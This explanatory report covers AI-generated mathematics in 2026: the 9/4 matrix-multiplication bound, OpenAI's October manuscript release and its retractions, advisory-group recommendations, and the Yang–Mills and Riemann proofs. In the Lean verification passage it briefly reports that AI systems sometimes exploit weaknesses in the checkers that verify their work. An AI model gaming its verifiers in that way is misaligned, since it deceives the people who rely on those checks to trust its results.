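A matrix is a table of numbers. The usual school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. We can split any large matrix into four blocks, apply the same method to the blocks, and repeat it inside each one. The number of operations then grows like n^2.807 instead of n³.

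Mathematicians have since tried to find out how low the exponent can go. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had brought it below 2.376. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, points out that more than three decades of later work, including a record of 2.371177 in 2026, changed only the third decimal place. OpenAI's model reduced the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25.

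We can see the size of the step by setting n to a million and comparing the growth rates:

| Method | Exponent | nᵉˣᵖᵒⁿᵉⁿᵗ for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.371177 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| OpenAI | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Lowest conceivable | 2 | 10¹² |

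The improvements between 1990 and 2026 together reduce the number by about 6 per cent, and the new exponent reduces it by a further factor of five. These figures compare only growth rates. Actual operation counts also depend on each method's constant factor, which the exponent leaves out and which is gigantic for the later methods.

The new proof gets its saving from polynomials. Multiplying one with a coefficients by one with b coefficients seems to take ab multiplications, but a + b − 1 are enough. The product has a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at that many points determine it, and each value takes one multiplication. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how the model breaks these cheap products into small matrix multiplications. The simplest case of one of their steps fits on a few lines. Let ε be a tiny number, and take

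f = f₀ + f₁z

g = p + ε(q₀z + q₁z²) + rz³

The product of f and g has these coefficients:

| Power of z | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | f₀p |
| z | f₁p + εf₀q₀ |
| z² | ε(f₀q₁ + f₁q₀) |
| z³ | f₀r + εf₁q₁ |
| z⁴ | f₁r |

The first two rows give f times p, and the last two give f times r, apart from errors that vanish as ε shrinks. The middle row would be empty without the q's. Dividing it by ε gives f₀q₁ + f₁q₀, which is the kind of sum that makes up an entry of a matrix product. Doing these three tasks together takes five multiplications, instead of the six needed to do them separately. A standard technique removes the small errors without affecting the exponent.

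All three tasks share the input f, but a saving is useful only if it applies to independent tasks. The usual approach, the laser method that Strassen introduced in 1987, throws away overlapping pieces until the remaining ones are independent, which loses much of the saving. The model found a way to make many copies of the whole problem independent while keeping all the pieces, with only a constant-factor overhead.

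Li considers this the heart of the proof and demonstrates it convincingly. Applying it once to the example Strassen used to introduce the laser method improves the 1987 bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which alone would have beaten every record before October 2026. It also explains why decades of refinement had achieved so little, since other researchers had proved in 2015 that a broad version of the laser method, applied to the usual starting point, could not get below 2.3078.

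The manuscript is 13 pages long and has a Lean proof for matrices of complex numbers. It proves that an algorithm with the new exponent exists but does not construct one. On 30 October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied an explicit algorithm for matrices of whole numbers. Pass calls it "galactic", a computer science term for an algorithm that would be useful only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever have.

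Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) did the same with a simpler argument. Amanov and colleagues also proved that multiplying a long, thin n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes hardly more than n⁴ operations. The answer has n⁴ entries, so this is about as fast as writing it down. However, they showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can get the exponent for square matrices below 9/4, so a further improvement would need another new idea.

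### Importance and originality

Few specialists disputed that the problems were important. Aaronson called 6 October one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' collection, the group theorist Xiaolei Wu recalled finding almost all of his field's major open problems in the group theory section, though not the Whitehead conjecture. Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues counted apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had ranked the problems.

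The reactions date from the first few days, when hardly anyone had read the proofs, and the people who wrote in chose to do so. But judging whether a problem matters doesn't require reading its solution. Mathematicians had ranked these problems highly for years, long before they had any reason to be impressed by OpenAI. (Wu did notice that some people were still claiming that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important after all.)

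The results also varied greatly in importance. The catalogue of computer science and combinatorics includes a proof that the first player can complete a snake-shaped pattern called Snaky within 21 moves, which solves a nice puzzle but will not change a field much. Xie chose the 38 most prominent families, so the average family is presumably less impressive.

Originality is harder to judge, because it depends on how the proofs work. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a different field. Two papers that use it, one by Sauer and Sabine Braun and the other by Hannah Alpert, appear in the solutions of families 207 and 335, two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative". The quasi-Riemann proof impressed people more for its conclusion than its method.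 Leech and colleagues quote Frank Calegari, who had not imagined that anyone would prove the result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, but they found that the proof's main contribution was to make two existing methods work together.

Across the 38 families, Xie found some apparently new ideas and many established methods used in unexpected places. For example, the model used a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a famous question about Thompson's group F. Xie found no new theory comparable to the great frameworks of modern geometry, but few human mathematicians ever meet that standard. Borrowing a method from another field doesn't make a proof unoriginal either, and mathematicians often admire proofs for doing so.

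The release also weakens the distinction between counterexamples and proofs that had reassured Gowers in May. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. The plane-colouring theorem and the matrix bound are not, and within weeks other mathematicians found an idea in each proof that they could use elsewhere.

Some of the apparent novelty came from missing citations. According to Xie, the argument for matrix multiplication follows a pattern from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that OpenAI's manuscript does not cite. In another manuscript, about the equations for fast-moving charged particles, one of the main steps resembles earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times, but the manuscript does not mention them. Comparing the two documents would have caught the omission, but outsiders cannot make that comparison for the other 362 results because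 only ten have a public summary.

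## How the results were checked, corrected and rewritten, October to December 2026

Mathematicians had about two weeks' warning of the October release. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in a notice titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had now solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The advisory group, known as AGMAI, launched at the same time, and its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to publish the results.

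### Nine advisers

OpenAI had first approached a few mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited the others to join. AGMAI lists nine members:

- François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris)
- Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge)
- Martin Hairer (EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London)
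- Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley)
- Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford)
- Ravi Vakil (Stanford)
- Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard)

Gowers, Hairer and Witten have Fields Medals, but only Hairer was among the 25 medallists behind the September declaration. The group will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but it cannot force a company to follow its advice.

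It asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. "A clear plurality" of respondents, possibly less than half, supported its recommendations of 29 September.

AGMAI starts from three principles. A company with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. If nobody understands the results yet, the company must help people understand them, including with money. Mathematicians, not the company, should direct that work.

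The first principle complicates the complaint that OpenAI published too much at once. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and cited AGMAI against it, but AGMAI had asked companies not to withhold finished results. That is a reasonable request, because between 21 September and 6 October anyone working on a well-known problem had to wonder whether OpenAI already had the answer.

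### The requests and the release

If a mathematician fully understands an AI result, AGMAI wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as is customary. The other recommendations are for results that nobody understands yet, which probably include most of the October release. OpenAI said it had drawn on these recommendations.

| AGMAI's request, 29 September | OpenAI's release, 6 October |
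|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model found it independently | Citations often incomplete; rules for adding them later; better citations promised for future releases |
| Rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction | Quality very uneven; improvement promised for future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | OpenAI's own GitHub page, with a record of changes; the company was looking at alternatives |
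| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | An unnamed internal model; prompts and summaries for ten results; an average for the computing used |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly what is missing | Lean proofs for about two in five results; more promised |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose the problems | A total of about 4,000 attempted problems; little about the choice |
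| Pay for work on understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions | Workshops, conferences and special programmes promised |

OpenAI had only a week to respond, which partly excuses it for not finding another host. The short deadline is a weaker excuse for the citations. AGMAI wrote that companies can easily use language models to improve a first draft substantially, and that they should try even if the result falls short of the usual standard. Some of the manuscripts were also more than two weeks old by 6 October. The missing prompts are even harder to explain, because OpenAI presumably had them on file.

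Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, complained the next day that OpenAI had described its method only as the "same procedure" with an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go before Lean checked it, or revised its proofs using Lean's feedback. If it used the feedback, the system might do much worse on questions that no program can check. Marcus, who was writing in a hurry before a long flight, also wrote that "we know nothing about the failure rate". That was too strong, since OpenAI had published the number of problems it tried.

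According to Capucci's (2026) summary on Mastodon, AGMAI also said that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. OpenAI said it was working towards releasing the model, and gave this as a reason to keep testing it on mathematics, despite AGMAI's request to stop.

### The share checked in Lean

By 10 October, 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. That is about 156 of the 372. No later figure has appeared, although OpenAI promised to add more proofs.

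For those 156, the logic is not in doubt, but Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended problems. To make this easier, AGMAI had suggested that each Lean proof come with a "challenge file" for Comparator, the program that outsiders can also use to check the Navier–Stokes proof. This file contains the statement without the proof. A specialist reads it to see whether it expresses the right problem, and Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The specialist can then skip thousands of lines of code, but still has to read the definitions on which the statement depends.

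The other 216 or so results needed human readers, at least until Lean proofs arrived.

### A sign error

On 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign. The company said the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

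Some wrong signs are harmless slips, but others invalidate a proof, because many proofs work by showing that two quantities cancel. If a calculation gives 5 − 5, the result is zero and the argument can continue. If the minus sign should have been a plus, the result is 10, and everything that relied on the zero fails.

One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces called abelian varieties. These classes are a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The conjecture is, roughly, that certain features of a space defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller spaces inside it that are also defined by such equations. A withdrawal means that a manuscript does not prove its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

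The file name contains the date 18 September, so OpenAI had the manuscript for 18 days before publishing it. The mistake was found within a day of publication, which suggests that a few outside specialists might have caught it if they had read the manuscript in confidence before the release. A complete Lean proof would have exposed it too, so these manuscripts presumably did not have one.

The case also shows a risk in publishing so many connected papers at once. Mathematicians normally build on a new theorem after others have had time to check it. Here the model had already written two more papers that relied on a result containing an error.

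By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. With the three withdrawals, that made 17 out of 722, or 2.4 per cent. Leech and colleagues considered this normal for frontier research, where authors often have to fix a first version. But after four days hardly anyone had read most of the manuscripts, so the true number of faulty ones was probably higher.

EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) reported on 18 October that the catalogue contained 719 manuscripts in 372 result families, so OpenAI had made no further net withdrawals by then. The number of families had not changed when OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts, so anyone quoting 372 in November is using the same figure as before that correction.

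### Correct and hard to read

The blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting reactions two days after the release. It printed each person's name but not their university or career stage, so that a professor's view would not count for more than a student's.

The same people were often both impressed and unhappy. Henry Wilton cared about at least a dozen of the solved problems, including the Cannon conjecture about groups that behave like the symmetries of a curved three-dimensional space. After a quick look, Wilton thought the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and would take months to check and digest. Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians had learned many new facts, but that the goal must always be human understanding. Williams felt that an era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart was ending, which was sad for those who enjoy solving them. Roman Sauer, who had found a favourite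 trick of his in two of the solutions, was more hopeful. He thought mathematicians should widen their idea of what their work is, because retreating to whatever still seems uniquely human would leave them with less and less to do.

An ordinary paper is often hard to read as well, but it has an author who can answer questions, and OpenAI named none.

Wilton also objected that OpenAI had not submitted the results to journals. Proofs and Prompts' collection cites this, along with the missing authors, as a sign that the company wants to do away with the field's customs. But submitting the results would have overwhelmed the referees, and AGMAI recommended submitting papers to journals only if a responsible mathematician fully understands them.

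Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has duties to the field. At a minimum, they must explain what they did and say which steps are new and which are well known. If an important idea was badly explained when it first appeared, they should also explain it better. By that standard, OpenAI had submitted hundreds of weak first drafts, of the kind that journals routinely send back. The ideas in such papers do not become common knowledge until somebody fixes the exposition.

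This test is useful for assessing the release because mathematicians can apply it to a model's preprint as they would to a colleague's, without needing a theory of AI. They can also judge the exposition separately from the result. Referees who ask for a thorough revision often believe the theorem and want the paper to succeed.

Two of Huiberts's points are less fair. She accuses OpenAI of "salami-slicing" 372 results into 719 files. The term usually means spreading one result over several papers to lengthen a publication list. OpenAI does not need a longer list, and it sorted the related files into 372 families itself. She also writes that people who post unpolished manuscripts embarrass themselves. But in September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and separately Dor Minzer and two students, posted unpolished work because they feared OpenAI would publish first. Few colleagues seem to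 have thought less of them for it. The difference is that they apologised for the state of the text or warned readers about it, and somebody was there to answer questions.

### The community's own edition

On 24 October four researchers opened a public project to rewrite the papers. They explained in a guest post on Tao's blog, *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI's write-ups can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. The four are Abhinav Nellore of Oregon Health & Science University, Johannes Schmitt, Soledad Villar of Johns Hopkins University and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin.

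The project is on GitHub, like the original release, but OpenAI does not run it. The founders invite students, postdoctoral researchers, professors and enthusiasts to take part, and ask prospective reviewers and administrators which of OpenAI's subject categories they know well enough for the role. An enthusiast can therefore suggest a clearer paragraph and a specialist can judge whether it is still correct.

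That second step matters because rewriting can make a correct proof incorrect, for example if an editor shortens a calculation or replaces a strange term with a familiar one that means something slightly different. Where a Lean proof exists, readers can at least be sure that the theorem is true, even if the new explanation contains a mistake. For the other results, a revision needs nearly as much care as the original.

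A second site, MathHelm (2026), followed in November as a place to discuss AI-generated papers. Its scientific committee presented it in another guest post on Tao's blog. The committee wrote about checking papers, but it also wanted mathematicians to be able to talk through their uncertainty and support one another while their field changed so quickly. AGMAI had thought that a repository with room for comments would be especially useful. A reader who works out an obscure step can then explain it there, so others don't have to repeat the work.

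### Landau–Siegel zeros

Tao's work on one of the October papers is an example of what people can add to an existing proof. The paper is about Landau–Siegel zeros, a difficulty that number theorists have had to work around for about ninety years.

When a prime other than 5 is divided by 5, the remainder is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and in the long run each turns up about a quarter of the time. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet's work in the 1830s led to a proof that, for any divisor, the primes end up evenly spread over the remainders that share no factor with the divisor other than 1. But for a very large divisor, mathematicians could not rule out that the primes were spread very unevenly for an extremely long time first.

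Dirichlet studied the question with functions now called L-functions. The one for the divisor 4 is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

and at s = 1 it equals π/4, or about 0.785. Each divisor has its own functions of this kind. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a number very slightly below 1 at which one of them equals zero. If there were such a zero for some large divisor, nearly all the primes in a long stretch would fall into half of the allowed remainders, and the other half would get hardly any.

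Nobody had found a Siegel zero, and most specialists believed that none existed. But because nobody had proved this, many theorems needed an extra condition or came with constants that nobody could calculate. Some mathematicians studied what would follow if such zeros did exist. In *The Hardy--Littlewood--Chowla conjecture in the presence of a Siegel zero* (2021), Tao and Teräväinen made that assumption and proved a combined version of two famous conjectures, one of which predicts how often primes occur in patterns such as pairs that differ by 2.

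That theorem remains correct, but with no Landau–Siegel zeros it has nothing to apply to.

On 19 October Tao published a sketch of the proof that these zeros do not exist. A sketch leaves out the routine estimates so that readers can see the few key steps, and it is usually what specialists want to read first. The next day he suggested an experiment in which people who wanted to understand the argument better would use AI as an assistant. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) uses an older question known as the tenth discriminant problem.

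That problem is about numbers of the form a + b√−d. For ordinary whole numbers, there is only one way to break a number into primes. This can fail in larger number systems. With d = 5, for example,

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

and none of the four factors breaks down any further. Nine values of d were known for which factorisation is unique, the largest being 163. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there could be at most one more. It took until the 1960s for mathematicians to agree that there is no tenth.

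A formula of Dirichlet's connects this with L-functions. When factorisation is unique and d is one of the larger values on the list, the corresponding function satisfies

L(1) = π/√d

For d = 163, L(1) is about 0.25. If there were a tenth value of d, around a trillion, L(1) would be about 0.000003. An L(1) that small would force the function to have a zero just below 1, called a Landau–Siegel zero.

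An argument that excludes those zeros should therefore also exclude a tenth value of d, at least above some size. Working out that size gives a concrete number that shows how much the argument achieves and which steps are wasteful, and lets us compare it with other arguments. Mathematicians have known for decades that there is no tenth value, so nobody needs the answer for its own sake. The exercise is useful because people have to understand the proof to do it.

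Tao had described the general idea in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. According to *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), the talk was originally about machine-assisted proof but changed significantly because of recent events. Tao argued for putting less weight on solving open problems automatically, and for AI tools that sustain the mathematical community and its understanding.

In November a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers all of Dirichlet's L-functions, made the October paper's conclusion redundant, because the hypothesis rules out zeros as close to 1 as Landau–Siegel zeros would be. But Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked this result last of three new ones by how "digested" they were. For now, readers may still learn more from the October argument about why there are no Landau–Siegel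 zeros.

### Who should do this work

All this takes skilled people a lot of time, and people disagree about whether they should do it unpaid. In September, the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* had already objected that companies rely on unpaid work by mathematicians to verify, explain and sometimes discredit their results.

By mid-October, a "big AI company" was offering to spend $5 million to get mathematicians to read AI-generated papers, or about $7,000 per paper, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a Mastodon server for mathematicians. The post does not name the company, but $5 million divided by 719 is $6,954, so it is almost certainly OpenAI. By the same estimate, $7,000 pays an expert consultant for about seven days.

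Spending seven working days on each of the 719 manuscripts would take one person more than 5,000 working days, or over 20 years. A week may be more than enough for a short counterexample, but it would barely be a start on the Unique Games Conjecture. Lei and Ren needed about two months and more than 250 pages to write out the Navier–Stokes proof.

If each of the 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, the computing cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, excluding model training and the extra effort on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Reading the papers may therefore cost more than generating them did, and universities would bear that larger cost if the company paid only for the computing.

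Volunteers have reasons to start anyway. Specialists need to know what is true in their own field and can't wait for a company to write more clearly. AGMAI also insisted that a company should not direct the work of understanding the results, which is easier to ensure when mathematicians organise it themselves, so it wanted existing non-profit institutions to distribute any money from the companies.

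On the other hand, if people reliably repair the citations and exposition for free within a few months, OpenAI has less reason to fix its next papers before publishing them. The revised papers are also public, so companies could use them to train models that write better proofs. Paying the volunteers would not remove either problem, but it would give OpenAI a financial reason to publish cleaner manuscripts.

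Academics work for professional recognition as well as pay. A young mathematician who spends three months making somebody else's proof readable needs a hiring committee to count that work. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss changes to academic practice. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities recognise more kinds of scholarly work, that publications make room for exposition, and that people get credit for taking part in large collaborations. The participants wanted formal proof to supplement existing practice and specialists to maintain shared libraries of checked mathematics. They admitted that many of the changes would temporarily give faculty more work.

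No count of finished revisions in the community's edition has surfaced, so it is unclear how much of the October release volunteers have rewritten.

Publishing a readable proof in the first place is the surest way to spare them the work. The most digested of the three results on Tao's November list was a proof that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu produced it with heavy help from AI, and it came with both a Lean version and a text written for people.

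## The Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs, October and November 2026

On 26 October, two days after the volunteers began rewriting the October manuscripts, OpenAI announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The first is related to the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. The second refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that 3SAT takes exponential time to solve. The third is about quantum physics and includes a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, which is half of a Millennium Prize Problem.

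Twenty-five days later, an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By then the companies could have read the September declaration and AGMAI's recommendations, so the two proofs are a test of whether the companies had changed how they publish.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills generalised electromagnetism. The force carriers in electromagnetism are photons, which have no electric charge and so hardly affect one another, whereas the carriers in Yang–Mills theory are charged and push and pull on one another. Physicists use one version of the theory to describe the strong nuclear force, whose carriers, the gluons, hold quarks together inside protons and neutrons. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory has only the carriers and no quarks.

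The theory's predictions agree with experiments, so it may seem odd to ask whether it exists. The question is whether physicists' calculations describe a definite mathematical object. A quantum field has no single definite configuration, so physicists average over every possible configuration A, giving each one the weight

e^(−S(A)/g²)

Here S(A) measures how strongly the field varies, and g is the strength of the interaction. (This version treats time like a fourth direction in space.) But a field has values at infinitely many points, and there is no ready-made way to average over infinitely many variables.

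The usual plan for getting round this has four steps:

1. Replace space and time with a finite grid of spacing a. There are now finitely many variables, so the average makes sense.
2. Make a smaller and smaller, and adjust g each time so that the physics at ordinary distances stays the same.
3. Prove that the averages approach definite limits.
4. Prove that the limit behaves like a quantum field theory. For example, it must look the same from every direction, although the grid does not.

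In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered that the interaction gets weaker at short distances. In the second step, g² therefore has to shrink, but only about as fast as 1/ln(1/a). Reducing the spacing a from a thousandth of some reference length to a millionth only halves g². The interaction weakens so slowly that the errors are hard to control all the way to the limit. Tadeusz Bałaban made substantial progress with the grid in the 1980s, but nobody had completed the argument in four dimensions. OpenAI's model proved that the four-dimensional theory exists.

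### The mass gap

*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem, asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a mass gap. The gap, Δ, is the smallest energy that anything in the theory can have above that of empty space. If Δ is greater than zero, the theory has no massless particles.

Light has no such gap, because we can always choose a longer wavelength, whose photons have less energy. Gluons, like photons, have no mass of their own, but computer simulations indicate that in the pure theory they always clump together into particles called glueballs, the lightest of which is nearly twice as heavy as a proton. A gap would also mean that the effect of a disturbance dies away with distance r at least as fast as e^(−Δr), in suitable units. This would help explain why we never notice the strong force outside atomic nuclei.

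The new proof establishes existence but not the mass gap, which was still open at the start of December. The million-dollar prize requires a proof of both.

### Five experts and a theorem that was too weak

OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the new results. For Yang–Mills it approached five physicists: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, the chair, shared a Nobel Prize for the 1973 discovery of asymptotic freedom, and Jaffe co-wrote the description of the prize problem.

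The physicists checking the proof kept it private. On 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Two days later, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) described the pressure on them to publish. They hoped to release the Lean version the following week and the 1,147 pages written for people later. The Lean version came out on 10 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

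The committee gave its verdict in a further statement on 25 November. A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, so Douglas and colleagues had concentrated on whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory.

The statement does not describe the weakness. One possible example is a theorem that asserts only that some quantum field theory with the standard properties exists in four dimensions. A theory of particles that never interact would satisfy it, and mathematicians have long known how to construct one. Lean would accept that proof, just as it accepts the theorem about even numbers that allows fractions.

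The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the proof passed them. So the fault was in the theorem OpenAI had chosen to state, and the model had constructed the right theory. But checking the proof in Lean could not have shown this, and few people would have known what to test for.

The five also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. They do not name that work in the statement.

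They accepted a narrower result than the one OpenAI announced. The company's heading is "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model", which covers the full theory of the strong force, including quarks, and more. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, describes pure Yang–Mills as a "subproblem" of this. On 25 November the committee released all its remaining material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed, along with the problems it already knew of.

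### Where the zeros lie

The Riemann hypothesis is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

whose value at s = 3 is the number that Apéry proved irrational. Euler found that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

Multiplying out the product gives exactly one term for each whole number, because each breaks into primes in exactly one way. This is how a sum over all whole numbers can contain information about primes.

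The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to prove. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The first is at about 1/2 + 14.13i. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Adding up these chances gives li(x), an estimate of the number of primes up to x. Riemann found that the error in this estimate is essentially a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows roughly like x^β. If every β is 1/2, the waves grow only about as fast as √x. A single zero with β = 0.9 would eventually cause far larger errors. When x is 10²⁴, x^0.9 is about four billion times √x.

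The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved in October, put a ceiling on β somewhere below 1. The full hypothesis lowers it to 1/2. It cannot go any lower, because for every zero with real part β there is another with real part 1 − β. Lowell Schoenfeld worked out in 1976 that the error would then be at most √x ln x / 8π, except for small x:

| x | Primes up to x | Actual error of li(x) | Largest error the hypothesis allows |
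|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 | about 550 |
| 10⁹ | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | about 26,000 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | about 1.1 million |

Computers had confirmed these cases long ago, but a proof covers every larger x as well.

The hypothesis is less informative about the gaps between consecutive primes. It implies that the gap after x is never much more than √x ln x, which is about 28 million when x is a trillion, but the longest gap below a trillion is only 540.

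### A proof with no paper

Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a PDF on a personal website. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes the announcement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says that is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

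No paper accompanied it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and became an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The main idea is therefore known only in outline. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the search, which began in a simpler mathematical setting and moved towards one where two ideas might work together. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Without a readable proof, other mathematicians cannot easily tell what the two ideas contribute or why they work together.

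They cannot easily compare the argument with earlier plans either. In February, *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) set out a method that uses only the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to approximate the first 50 zeros. The best approximation is accurate to more than 50 decimal places and the worst to about three, and all of them lie exactly on Riemann's line. The paper suggested using more and more primes and proving that the approximations approach the true zeros, which would then have to lie on the line too. Claude's proof may or may not use something similar.

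Despite this, there is very good reason to believe the proof is correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained a week earlier why Lean code from an AI system needs extra tests. Lean had recently had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false theorem, and AI systems sometimes exploit weaknesses in the programs that check their work. On 21 November a group of independent mathematicians reported that several Lean checkers had verified every step. A bug in one checker could not have let a false proof through unless the others failed too.

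The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof the same day. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that they had "full confidence" in it.

That leaves the statement, which had been the weak point of the Yang–Mills proof. Here mathematicians had settled it in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built up the theory of these functions in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It fits on a few lines:

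```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number `s`, and `s` is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of `s` is 1/2. The function is infinite at 1, but Lean has to give it some value there, so the statement excludes that point. People wrote the statement before the proof existed, so no model could have adjusted it to make the problem easier.

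The proof is far shorter than the 10 billion lines Bachman had imagined in June, but as in that scenario, mathematicians know the hypothesis is true and cannot yet explain why. The lack of a paper may also delay the million-dollar prize, since the Clay Institute considers only published solutions.

### Did the companies change their conduct?

OpenAI changed who examines its results and who controls the files, but its manuscripts show little sign of improvement. The Riemann announcement is weaker evidence because it came from the website of one Anthropic employee, Alpöge, who had also published the Jacobian counterexample personally in July.

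OpenAI apparently asked no outside specialists to review its Navier–Stokes solution before announcing it. For Yang–Mills, it brought in five leading experts and said its release process was evolving in response to feedback from academics. The files are in a repository the committee runs, which is closer to what AGMAI had asked for than OpenAI's own page.

But OpenAI announced the result before the committee had checked it. Mathematicians had no proof to read for 15 days, which annoyed some of them. Confidential review before the announcement would have avoided this, but it would also have meant withholding the finished result for longer, which AGMAI had asked companies not to do.

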